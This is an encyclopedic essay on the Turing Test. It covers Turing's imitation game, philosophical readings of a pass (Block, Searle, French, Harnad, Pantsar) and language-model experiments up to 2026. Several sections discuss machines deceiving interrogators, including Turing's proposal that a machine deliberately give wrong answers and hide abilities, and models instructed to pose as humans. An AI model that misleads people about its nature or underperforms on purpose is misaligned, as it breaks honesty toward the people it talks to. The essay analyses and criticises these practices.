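# The Turing Test as a Measure of Intelligence and of Moral Deliberation

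## What is the Turing Test, and what did Turing claim for it?

The Turing Test is a test of machine intelligence. A person exchanges typed messages with a machine and another human, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as "the imitation game", and it became the best-known test of its kind. Later writers have used the format to test for other qualities, including creativity, empathy and moral agency.

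The interrogator is the person who asks the questions and gives the verdict. In a three-party test, the interrogator questions a machine and a human and compares them directly, while in a two-party test, the interrogator talks to only one of them and says which it is. Researchers now mostly test large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text, and then trained further to hold conversations. Turing had no such programs in 1950, when he estimated the Manchester computer's storage capacity at about 165,000 binary digits, or about 20 kilobytes.

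### From a question to a game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it in that form. An answer seems to need definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions have to follow ordinary usage, he argued, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which is absurd. Ordinary usage would also have counted against him. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, points out that an Oxford dictionary of the time defined a machine by contrast with a being that has life, consciousness and will, which made "thinking machine" close to a contradiction in terms. Turing replaced the question with one about a game.

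The game is first played without a machine, by a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of his hair, for example, he may describe a woman's haircut. B tries to help C. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, but this helps little because A can also insist that he is the woman. The answers are typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that C cannot identify the players by their voices.

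Then Turing put a machine in A's place. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator would now go wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. The error rate in the human game is therefore the standard of comparison. Turing did not say at that point whether the machine's rival was still a woman, but eight pages later he gave B's part to a man. The usual modern description, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* follows, leaves out the players' sex and has the interrogator decide which player is the person and which is the machine.

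Typing disguises the players' voices and also serves Turing's aim of drawing a sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it up in artificial flesh. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator has only words to go on and "cannot demand practical demonstrations" if players brag about their charm, strength or heroism. The questions can still cover almost any field of human endeavour.

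Turing saw that the game puts the machine at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would fail immediately because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the game badly. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. Proudfoot (2024) concludes in *The Turing Test* that, for Turing, success in the game is sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so the game provides a criterion, not a definition.

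Turing also restricted the machines in the game to digital computers. He was asking about "imaginable computers" rather than those of 1950, so he did not think the question could be settled by gathering some interrogators, running the game immediately and compiling statistics. The restriction excludes less than one might expect, because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves in jumps between a finite number of distinct states. One such computer can therefore stand in for all these machines, and the question becomes whether more storage, more speed and the right program would let it play A's part well.

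### The 70 per cent forecast

Turing gave a figure for success only once. He believed that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time is wrong three times in ten, which is still much better than random guessing, which is wrong half the time.

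This sentence is a forecast, though people have often read it as the pass mark. Turing introduced it as a statement of his own beliefs and paired it with a second prediction, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The forecast also doesn't match the question he had set. If interrogators in the man-woman game were right 60 per cent of the time, a machine that they identified correctly 70 per cent of the time would fulfil the forecast but fool them less often than the man did.

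The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings, for which Turing's forecast gives particular values. Proudfoot notes that Turing did not prescribe how long a game should last or how many games should be played. Scholars still disagree about how to score the test. Some use the 70 per cent figure, some require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and some return to the comparison with the man-woman game. A machine could pass under one of these rules and fail under another on the same transcripts.

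Turing based the fifty years on a guess about programming. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job. Working every day, they would produce about 10⁹ digits. He found this too slow and proposed instead writing a program for something like a child's mind and then educating it.

### The wrong sum

One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. A person adding on paper would make the same error by forgetting to carry the one from the tens column into the hundreds, and would take about as long to answer.

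Turing did not comment on the error where it occurs. Fourteen pages later he considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, because it would never get one wrong. He answered that a machine programmed for the game would not try to give the right answers; it "would deliberately introduce mistakes" calculated to confuse the interrogator. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, reads the example more gently, as an illustration that machines should be allowed to err, especially while they learn. A passage near the end of the 1950 paper supports this reading. Turing expected there that human fallibility would arise naturally in a machine that had been taught. But he also told readers to reconcile that remark with his earlier pages about planned mistakes, which suggests that he saw a tension between the two.

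On either account, a machine that instantly answers 105721 loses. The game measures resemblance to a human being, so a machine must hide any ability that exceeds a human's. Honesty can also be a handicap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of machines that refuse, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. An interrogator could identify them just by asking whether they are machines.

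### The viva voce

Turing thought questioning could do more than test the skill at disguise that the sum illustrates, as his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson shows. Jefferson, a colleague at Manchester, had said in a 1949 lecture that he would not accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness. He answered that, taken to the extreme, it implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same goes for other people. Instead of living by that rule, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

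He then pointed out that examiners already play the imitation game, without player B, whenever they hold a viva voce, an oral examination to discover whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Dickens's Mr Pickwick brings Christmas to mind, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick surely would not mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

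Each question changes the case a little, so recitation is not enough to answer it. A machine that only played a recording of someone reading a sonnet, the sort of device Turing took Jefferson to be dismissing as "an easy contrivance", could not respond when the examiner altered a word. The candidate has to draw on metre for the first reply, the associations of the seasons for the second, and a distinction between typical and special cases, which is not in the poem, for the last.

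This answers the charge of parroting well, but it is a weaker reply to Jefferson's actual demand, which was for feeling. Jefferson could have admired every answer and still asked whether the candidate felt anything when it wrote the line. Turing granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he denied that we have to solve it before we can answer the question about thinking. He expected most of his opponents to abandon their argument rather than accept that they could never know whether anyone else thinks.

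The passage also shows that the test depends heavily on the interrogator, since one who accepts excuses learns much less than one who questions closely, as Turing's don does. In the earlier sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. The machine declines, saying it never could write poetry, and the interrogator moves on to arithmetic.

### The versions of 1948 and 1952

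Turing described the game more than once, and the rules changed. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, the game was chess. A player had to judge whether the moves came from a human opponent or a chess program, and Turing said he had done roughly this experiment. Proudfoot describes a human player alongside the program, as in 1950, whereas Gonçalves holds that only the 1950 game had a human being as control. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) was a BBC radio discussion between Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version a jury replaced the single interrogator, and each member questioned one hidden player, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, which made it a two-party test instead of the three-party test of 1950. Turing saw that jurors afraid of being fooled might say "machine" every time without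 thinking, and a real man was occasionally included to catch them out.

IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, also by Proudfoot, reports that Newman asked in the same broadcast about a game with "no questions barred", and that Turing thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. This need not contradict his 1950 forecast of fifty years, which was only for a machine that could mislead an average interrogator three times in ten after five minutes. A machine could do that long before it could withstand unlimited questioning.

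### A practical test or a thought experiment?

Gonçalves argues that Turing meant the imitation game as a thought experiment, a device for argument like Galileo's falling bodies, and never intended anyone to recruit players and keep score. The players change over the course of the 1950 paper, and Gonçalves counts four pairings: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against another machine, and a machine against a man. Such changes would be careless in an experimental protocol, but they make sense in a thought experiment, since the physicist Ernst Mach described varying the case step by step as the basic method of thought experiments.

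Gonçalves also traces the game's odd features to disputes in 1949. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess as evidence of machine intelligence because its rules can be specified, and Jefferson had singled out speech as the mark of the human mind, so Turing moved from chess to conversation to answer their objections. Jefferson had also tied behaviour to sex hormones and joked that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Gonçalves reads the man who passes for a woman at the start of the paper as Turing's ironic reply. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda more than a contribution to philosophy, and said that Turing giggled as he read passages aloud.

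Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described", which is a difficulty for this view. Gonçalves replies that the experiment was the building of learning machines, since Turing next asked what steps to take now and proposed the child program. That reading seems strained, because the experiment Turing had described was a game with an average interrogator and a five-minute limit, and building a learning machine is how one would prepare for it. His worry in 1952 about lazy jurors also suggests that he pictured real people playing. Gonçalves does explain well why the paper is so loose about procedure, but an argument can begin as a provocation and still make a testable prediction.

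The dispute matters in practice because it affects which machines count as fair players. In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that they built up a previously intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside it. Gonçalves concludes that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player. Yet a year later, as IEEE Spectrum reports, Turing told his radio audience that the computer was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". On Proudfoot's reading, this would even let the machine pose as a foreigner to avoid awkward questions. Perhaps Turing meant to allow tricks that the machine had learnt for itself and forbid those that its makers had planted, but he did not say so. Anyone who now instructs a language model on how to behave in the game therefore has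 to decide what counts as cheating.

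## What would passing the test show about intelligence?

Philosophers have held at least four views about what a machine would show by winning the imitation game fairly under agreed rules. One is that passing is necessary for intelligence, so anything that fails is not intelligent. Another is that passing is sufficient, so anything that passes must be intelligent. A more modest view is that a pass is evidence of intelligence, which later findings could outweigh. A fourth is that withstanding this sort of questioning is part of what the word "intelligent" means.

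*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the claim about meaning with two comparisons. A child can fake a cold, because a cold is an infection and coughing is only a sign of it. But if Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is faking fluency, since talking like that is what being fluent is. People who accept the test think intelligence is like fluency, while those who reject it think something else has to lie behind the performance, though they disagree about what.

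The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker form of the claim about meaning, which it links to Wittgenstein's remark that an inner process "stands in need of outward criteria". In this form, passing the test establishes that a machine is intelligent only when combined with other facts about the machine, and it must be possible to state those facts without already calling the machine intelligent.

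### Why failing shows little

Almost nobody argues that passing the test is necessary for intelligence, and Turing himself rejected the idea. A toddler would fail, and intelligent creatures with a very different way of life or different conventions for conversation might fail too. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), adds that a machine might be able to act intelligently but believe that doing so is against its interests. A perceptive judge might also, he notes, recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style.

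The encyclopedia found one clear exception. Floridi and Chiriatti wrote in 2020 that an AI must pass the test to count as intelligent, but that passing is not enough. The encyclopedia replies that they must have some other test in mind. It also says that critics waste their effort when they call the test chauvinistic for recognising intelligence only in things that can talk to us, since Turing never made passing a requirement.

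### Three readings of a pass

Most of the argument is therefore about what follows if a machine passes the test. Proudfoot distinguishes three answers, each of which would also explain why Turing replaced his original question with a game.

On the behaviourist reading, there is nothing more to thinking than behaving as if one thinks, so a pass shows that the machine thinks. The 1952 broadcast gives this reading some support, because Newman took the rules to mean that "you are not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticize the method", and Turing did not correct him. But the reading makes the design of the game puzzling. If behaviour were all that mattered, Turing could have set the machine a series of tasks and checked the results, without an interrogator whom the machine tries to mislead.

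The philosopher James Moor proposed the inductive reading in 1976. On this view, a pass is good evidence that the machine thinks, but new evidence can overturn that inference. For example, everyone would withdraw the verdict if it turned out that a person had been operating the machine by remote control. According to the encyclopedia, the strength of the evidence depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator is, how good the human rival is and how many games they play. A program that typed random letters could in principle produce an hour of good conversation by luck, but repeating the game enough times makes such an accident arbitrarily improbable.

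Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that the imitation game tests only one ability. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when it only sucks up dust. According to the encyclopedia, however, conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, knowledge of politics and much else, and a machine that excels at the game and can do nothing else is "inconceivable". That claim is too strong. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, cites a 2023 report that a version of ChatGPT scored 155 on a verbal IQ test and still often failed at simple reasoning. An IQ test is not the imitation game, and that version is long out of date, but the report shows that a machine can have strong verbal skill and still reason poorly, a combination that is rare in people. An interrogator who assumes that the two abilities go together will read too much into a fluent answer.

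Proudfoot's own reading, published in 2013, starts from a remark in Turing's 1948 report. He called intelligence an "emotional" concept and said that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by its properties. Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, which means that whether something counts as intelligent depends on how people respond to it. Many philosophers think colours work this way, so that something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. On Proudfoot's account, a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, played in the real world, and misleads that interrogator at least as often as the man does in the man-woman game. This makes sense of the interrogator's central role and of Turing's rule in 1952 that the jurors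 should not be experts on machines, since he thought people stop calling a process "thinking" once they can see how it works.

Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent but objects to Proudfoot's version. He separates two models. In the first, intelligence is like red, which depends only on our responses, so anything that looks red under the right conditions is red. In the second, it is like water, which people first picked out by its look, feel and taste, but those responses pointed to an underlying nature that turned out to be H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had another composition would not be water. Proudfoot declined to choose between the models on Turing's behalf because she thought the question anachronistic. Wheeler argues that she is committed to the first anyway, since she holds that facts about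 a machine's inner computation could never be evidence that it is intelligent.

He sees two problems with treating intelligence like red. First, the account may be circular. Philosophers can explain what it is to be red by referring to sensations, which are not themselves red, but an interrogator needs intelligence to reach a verdict. Second, the account does not explain mistakes well. Suppose an AI expert refuses to call a machine intelligent because she understands its program too well. Turing would have thought her wrong, but on this account she is wrong only because she disagrees with a novice. If intelligence is like water, she is wrong about the machine itself. A machine that passes the test then counts as intelligent provisionally, on the presumption that it has the right kind of computational organisation, and we can withdraw the verdict if it does not.

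Wheeler's version is the more plausible view of intelligence, but it gives up most of what set the response-dependent reading apart. If looking inside the machine can overturn the interrogator's verdict, that verdict is very close to the evidence in Moor's inductive reading. Wheeler would answer that the inductive reading cannot explain why Turing built the test around an interrogator, but that point is more about Turing than about intelligence. It is also doubtful that Turing held Wheeler's view. He did say that the properties of the object matter, but the remarks Wheeler quotes do not mention any underlying nature of intelligence. In one of them, Turing says he is tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand", a definition that depends on the observer.

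### A machine with every reply on file

Block's 1981 paper contains the best-known argument that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence. He made the behaviourist reading of the test as strong as he could before arguing against it.

Block began by removing the interrogator, because he thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its questioners are. His example of how easily people are fooled was ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block replaced the interrogator's verdict with a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence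 of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because the definition requires a capacity, it excludes a lucky performance but includes a paralysed person who could answer but cannot speak.

Then he described a machine that meets the definition. A typist can produce only a limited amount of text in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Imagine that a very large and clever team writes down every one of them in which one party's contributions all make sense. To keep the character consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine works like this:

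1. The interrogator types a remark.
2. The machine finds every conversation on its list that begins with that remark, picks one at random and types out the second line.
3. The interrogator types a reply. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth.
4. It carries on in the same way until the hour is up.

The machine never gives a foolish answer, and the team only has to write a longer list to prepare it for a longer test. Yet Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, somebody on the team thought of that pun, and the machine only looked it up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

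One objection is that the same could be said of any machine, since people program them all. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would produce answers its makers had never thought of, and the intelligence would be its own. Another objection is that Block changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside the machine. He answered with an example in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own against both. You think Jones is a genius until you learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves on the other board. You can change your mind about him without redefining intelligence, because the ordinary concept already allows for performances that merely pass on someone else's intelligence.

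Block's conclusion also allows for intelligent beings that work differently from us. He imagines Martians who are our equals in conversation, trade and scholarship but whose minds run on quite different principles, and he is happy to call them intelligent. His conclusion requires only that at least one way of producing replies does not count as intelligent.

The encyclopedia expresses more doubt that the machine lacks intelligence, because the machine processes information and that might be enough for some level of intelligence. Saving the definition this way seems to count too much as intelligent, since a searchable telephone directory also processes information.

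### How big is the list?

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. He replies that nobody could build the machine in the actual universe.

The calculation starts with the number of sensible conversations. English has 26 letters, but the context usually leaves little doubt about which comes next. Shieber assumes an average of one bit of uncertainty per character, the same as a coin toss. This is a cautious figure that favours Block, because a published estimate puts the upper bound at 1.75 bits. At one bit per character, each extra character doubles the number of sensible conversations. There are therefore about 2¹⁵⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁵¹, sensible conversations of 1,500 characters, which is about 300 words or a minute and a half of talk.

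The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated that the universe can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. Even if one bit could store an entire conversation, the list would need about 10³⁶¹ times that capacity. With only 10⁹⁰ bits, the machine could handle conversations of up to about 300 characters.

Block also described a smaller machine, which stores a tree that branches only on the interrogator's remarks and holds a single reply to each possible remark. If the interrogator types 750 of the 1,500 characters, the tree still needs about 2⁷⁵⁰ branches, or 10²²⁶, which is far too many to store. McDermott used a different counting method in 2014 and calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries.

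Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out the longest test that a memorising machine of a given size could pass. If people speak 200 words a minute, at five characters a word and one bit a character, a conversation uses about 16.7 bits a second. The longest test in seconds is then the base-2 logarithm of the store's capacity in bits, divided by 16.7. Shieber allowed an implausibly high density of one bit per Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A store the size of the universe would then hold about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, far above Lloyd's figure.

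| Store | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| A store small enough for signals to cross it and return in time | 26.9 seconds |
| A sphere about the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

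The times barely change because each extra second multiplies the storage needed by about 100,000. A universe ten times as old has a thousand times the volume, which adds only 0.6 seconds. None of these stores would last anywhere near Turing's five minutes.

Block asked for a capacity to handle any remark, but an interrogator can try only a few. Shieber also answers this worry, using the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which someone who cannot check a whole proof asks unpredictable questions about it until the chance of being deceived is negligible. If a machine could handle only 90 per cent of the remarks an interrogator might make, and the interrogator picked 50 of them independently, the machine would handle all 50 about once in 200 attempts. Success over a long run of unpredictable questions is therefore strong statistical evidence of a general capacity. Since no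 list could supply that capacity, a machine that has it must work out its answers from something far smaller than such a list.

Shieber's argument means that passing can still count as evidence of intelligence. Block described a machine that could pass without being intelligent, and Shieber shows that no interrogator will ever meet one. His argument does not prove that passing guarantees intelligence, and he says that he has defeated only Block's argument and that another might succeed. The encyclopedia points out that ruling out a giant list rules out only one way of simulating intelligence without having it, and that other ways could fit inside a real computer. A large language model is much too small to be Block's list, but its size does not settle whether it works out its answers in a way that Block would have counted as intelligent, and Block admitted that he could not say exactly what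 that takes.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's objection applies to any computer program, however clever. In a 1980 paper, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook that tells him which characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he matches shapes and follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's. The room would pass a Turing Test in Chinese, yet Searle would not understand a word of the conversation. He argued that a computer is in the same position because it also handles symbols by rules that refer only to their shape. If following the rules gives him no understanding, it cannot give a computer any either.

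The systems reply is that the whole system producing the answers might understand Chinese, even if the man in the room doesn't. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the boxes and the notes he makes as he goes. In the same way, a person can understand a sentence although no single nerve cell does. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

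Defenders of the systems reply can answer that the man who has memorised the rules could be running a second set of thoughts that he has no access to. If he is asked in English whether he likes fish, he will describe his own tastes, but if he is asked in Chinese, his answer will follow from the rules, which might describe somebody with different tastes. His saying in English "I don't understand Chinese" therefore does not obviously settle whether anything in his head understands it.

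The physicist Frank Tipler estimated that a person simulating such a program by hand would have to go through more than 100 million books in 100 seconds, which would require the output of 300 million large nuclear power stations. His numbers depend on the assumption that every answer requires a search through the whole library. Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, so he could allow the man a billion years for each reply. But the estimate does suggest caution about the intuition, because we picture a man with a book and some boxes, and a room like that could not carry on a conversation.

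The systems reply reveals a gap in Searle's argument, because a whole can have a property that one of its parts lacks, but it does not show that the whole system understands anything. Shieber is harsher, calling the premise that symbol manipulation can never produce intelligence "an article of faith". If Searle is right, however, his argument weakens the test more than Block's does. Block left open that a well-designed program could be intelligent, so a pass could still be evidence of intelligence. For Searle, a pass is no evidence of understanding once we know that it came from a digital computer running a program.

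### A test of having lived as a human

Block and Searle worried that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. In 1990 Robert French argued that the test is so closely tied to human life that no machine without our kind of experience would pass it. He thought passing would guarantee only a specifically human, "culturally-oriented" kind of intelligence, which made the test "virtually useless" as a test of intelligence in general.

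French relied on questions about associations that people pick up without noticing. In one game, the interrogator asks for ratings of made-up words as names. French expected English speakers to agree that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" a good one for a child's teddy bear. In another, players rate one kind of thing as an example of another, and he expected people to give a pen a higher rating as a weapon than a grand piano as a wheelbarrow. These answers come from growing up among particular words and objects, with a body that can handle some objects more easily than others. He also suggested measuring reaction times, since people recognise a word faster when a related word comes just before it.

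The encyclopedia's entry on the Turing test questions whether the answers are as uniform as French supposed. One author thinks "Flugly" is a terrible name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly", a word he knew from college. The entry also says that timing reactions goes against the purpose of the typed conversation, and that few ordinary interrogators would think of questions like these. A machine that learns might also pick up the associations as children do.

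That last reply looks better now than it did in 1990. French thought it almost impossible for programmers to identify all the relevant associations and write them in. Nobody writes them into a large language model, which is trained on text by people who already have them. Text will not contain everything people learn from having a body, so some of his questions might still expose a machine. But if a machine can learn the associations from human writing, French was probably too confident that machines would fail. His point about what the test measures then becomes more important, because two equally capable machines could get different results if only one had learnt from human writing. His argument still allows a pass to count as evidence of intelligence, but it implies that the test compares such machines unfairly, and it gives another reason not to conclude anything from a failure.

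### Adding a body

Some critics have tried to fix the test instead of abandoning it. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the total Turing Test, in which a robot must be indistinguishable from a human in what it does as well as in what it writes. He thought a test confined to text left out most of what people can do, including the abilities that connect their words to the things the words refer to.

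*The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)*, a 2025 dialogue, contains Harnad's more recent division of the test into levels. At T2, a machine matches human performance in words alone. T3, the total test, adds everything people do with their senses and limbs, including how they connect what they say to what they sense and do. A T3 robot could describe a cat on a mat and also pick up the cat. T4 also requires the observable workings of the robot's brain to match ours.

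T3 is not restricted to words, so a machine that talks well about cats but cannot recognise one would fail. It is less clear that this makes the test stricter in practice, because Harnad himself thinks a machine would probably need a robot's abilities to converse like a human at all. This leads to an objection by Larry Hauser, which the encyclopedia repeats: if only a machine that could pass T3 could pass T2, the text version already tests for both sets of abilities.

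Harnad's total test, T3, does not remove the other faults. Block had extended his machine to cover robots before Harnad proposed it. He suggested that Martian eyes might send the brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so the team could in principle list a sensible movement for each one. Passing T3 therefore no more logically guarantees intelligence than passing T2 does, although the list would be even further beyond what is physically possible. A follower of Searle can say that a camera only gives the program more symbols. French's complaint becomes stronger, since a robot must also share our bodily habits, and Pantsar objects that only robots that can move about could pass. Harnad himself holds that even T4 would not explain why any of this activity is accompanied by feeling.

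### Taking out the deception

Pantsar instead objects to the requirement to deceive. A machine can deceive without being intelligent. Many birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away from their nests, and biologists usually attribute this to instinct. An intelligent machine may also be unable to deceive, because users normally want to know when they are dealing with a computer, so few developers have any reason to teach it the skill. The requirement also rewards the wrong kind of design, such as the deliberate arithmetic mistakes that Turing described.

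Pantsar proposes a community-based intelligence test. Developers build a system to do something useful, such as proving mathematical theorems, without training it to pass as human. They then introduce it to an online community under a human-looking identity, and the members treat it as they would any newcomer. The members learn about the test only when it ends. A mathematical system might publish articles and correspond about them for a couple of years. If nobody had realized by then that it was a machine, it would pass, and Pantsar would be willing to call it intelligent in mathematics, without claiming anything about its other abilities.

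Pantsar admits that some deception remains, because the system needs a name, an email address and perhaps a university affiliation. He wants to remove only the deception of designing its answers to mislead. The distinction is reasonable, but the test would still favor deception if the system passes only when nobody can tell that it is a computer. A program that proved theorems much faster than any human would be recognized as a computer and fail. An honest system would also fail as soon as a member asked whether it was a computer. Pantsar replies that anyone who asks must already be suspicious, so the system deserves to fail, but the suspicion might have nothing to do with a lack of intelligence.

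He also mentions another way to score the test when the system is the only newcomer. The members rate one another's intelligence, and the system passes if they do not rate it below the rest. This comes much closer to removing the fault because it drops the requirement to imitate, so a brilliant but obviously inhuman mathematician could pass. However, it relies on the members' own idea of intelligence, and Block had already rejected a definition that does this as circular. The circularity matters less if the ratings are used only as evidence of intelligence.

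The community test provides far more evidence than Turing's game because it covers two years of mathematical work instead of five minutes of chat. Its judges are also not on the lookout for machines, so they will not mistake their human colleagues for computers, as interrogators often do. But because they don't know that they are judging, they may never test a member's understanding the way Turing's examiner did when he changed a word in the sonnet. Pantsar expects communities to weed out incompetent members for their own sake, which is more likely among mathematicians checking proofs than in a group that meets to chat. He has no plans to run the test, and he says that the ethics of giving a machine a human identity would need attention first.

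## Have machines passed, and what did the experiments measure?

Several large language models have now passed the Turing Test by a common modern standard, that interrogators do no better than guessing. Each model had instructions describing the sort of person to imitate, and the models usually failed when researchers removed the instructions. Earlier programs never met this standard, although one made headlines in 2014 by meeting a lower one.

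### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, was the first program that people treated as a candidate for passing the test. He had not built it for the test, and *Who are you?* (2026) notes that he objected when people saw it that way. PARRY, which imitated a paranoid patient in the early 1970s, was a more deliberate attempt. Psychiatrists tried to tell its interviews from those of real patients.

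The Loebner Prize then turned the test into an annual contest. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that it ran from 1990 to 2020 and that no system ever passed. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Shieber argued that such a contest rewarded tricks and did little for research. The organisers of the first contest had confined each program to one topic and told judges not to use trickery. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, where a nonsensical remark can pass for a joke.

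In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed, because a third of the judges at an event in London took it for a human after five minutes. The program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could blame his age and nationality for his poor English and patchy knowledge. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 per cent from a forecast by Turing, who had not proposed it as a pass mark.

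Language models soon did better. In an online game in 2023, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model playing a character. *Who are you?* reports that players correctly identified their partner in 68 per cent of all games, but in only 60 per cent of those against a machine.

### One witness at a time

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of more careful tests, beginning with a public website. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for real people.

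In the controlled 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group played witnesses, the study's term for the hidden players, and had to convince an interrogator that they were human. The other four groups were interrogators, who each had a single five-minute conversation with a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. The researchers instructed both GPT models to play a young person who wrote briefly, used slang, misspelt words and did not take the game very seriously. The software delayed the models' replies so that they would not arrive faster than a person could type.

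Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass for GPT-4 because 54 per cent is too close to 50 to rule out guessing.

In a two-party test, however, scoring 50 per cent does not make a machine indistinguishable from a person. The interrogators called real people human noticeably more often than they called GPT-4 human, and the gap was too large to put down to chance. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4s, they would have been right between 56 and 57 per cent of the time. In a version published under the same title, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on undergraduates with the same prompt and a later model, GPT-4o, and the gap disappeared. Interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77 per cent of the time and real people 71 per cent.

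### Two witnesses side by side

The three-party test ought to be harder for a machine. The interrogator can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human, so cannot make the mistake of calling both human. In two earlier three-party experiments, one of which Proudfoot co-wrote, interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) cite both experiments as a reason to try the format with newer models. They released their first results as a preprint in March 2025 and had added an experiment with longer games by the time the journal PNAS published the paper in May 2026.

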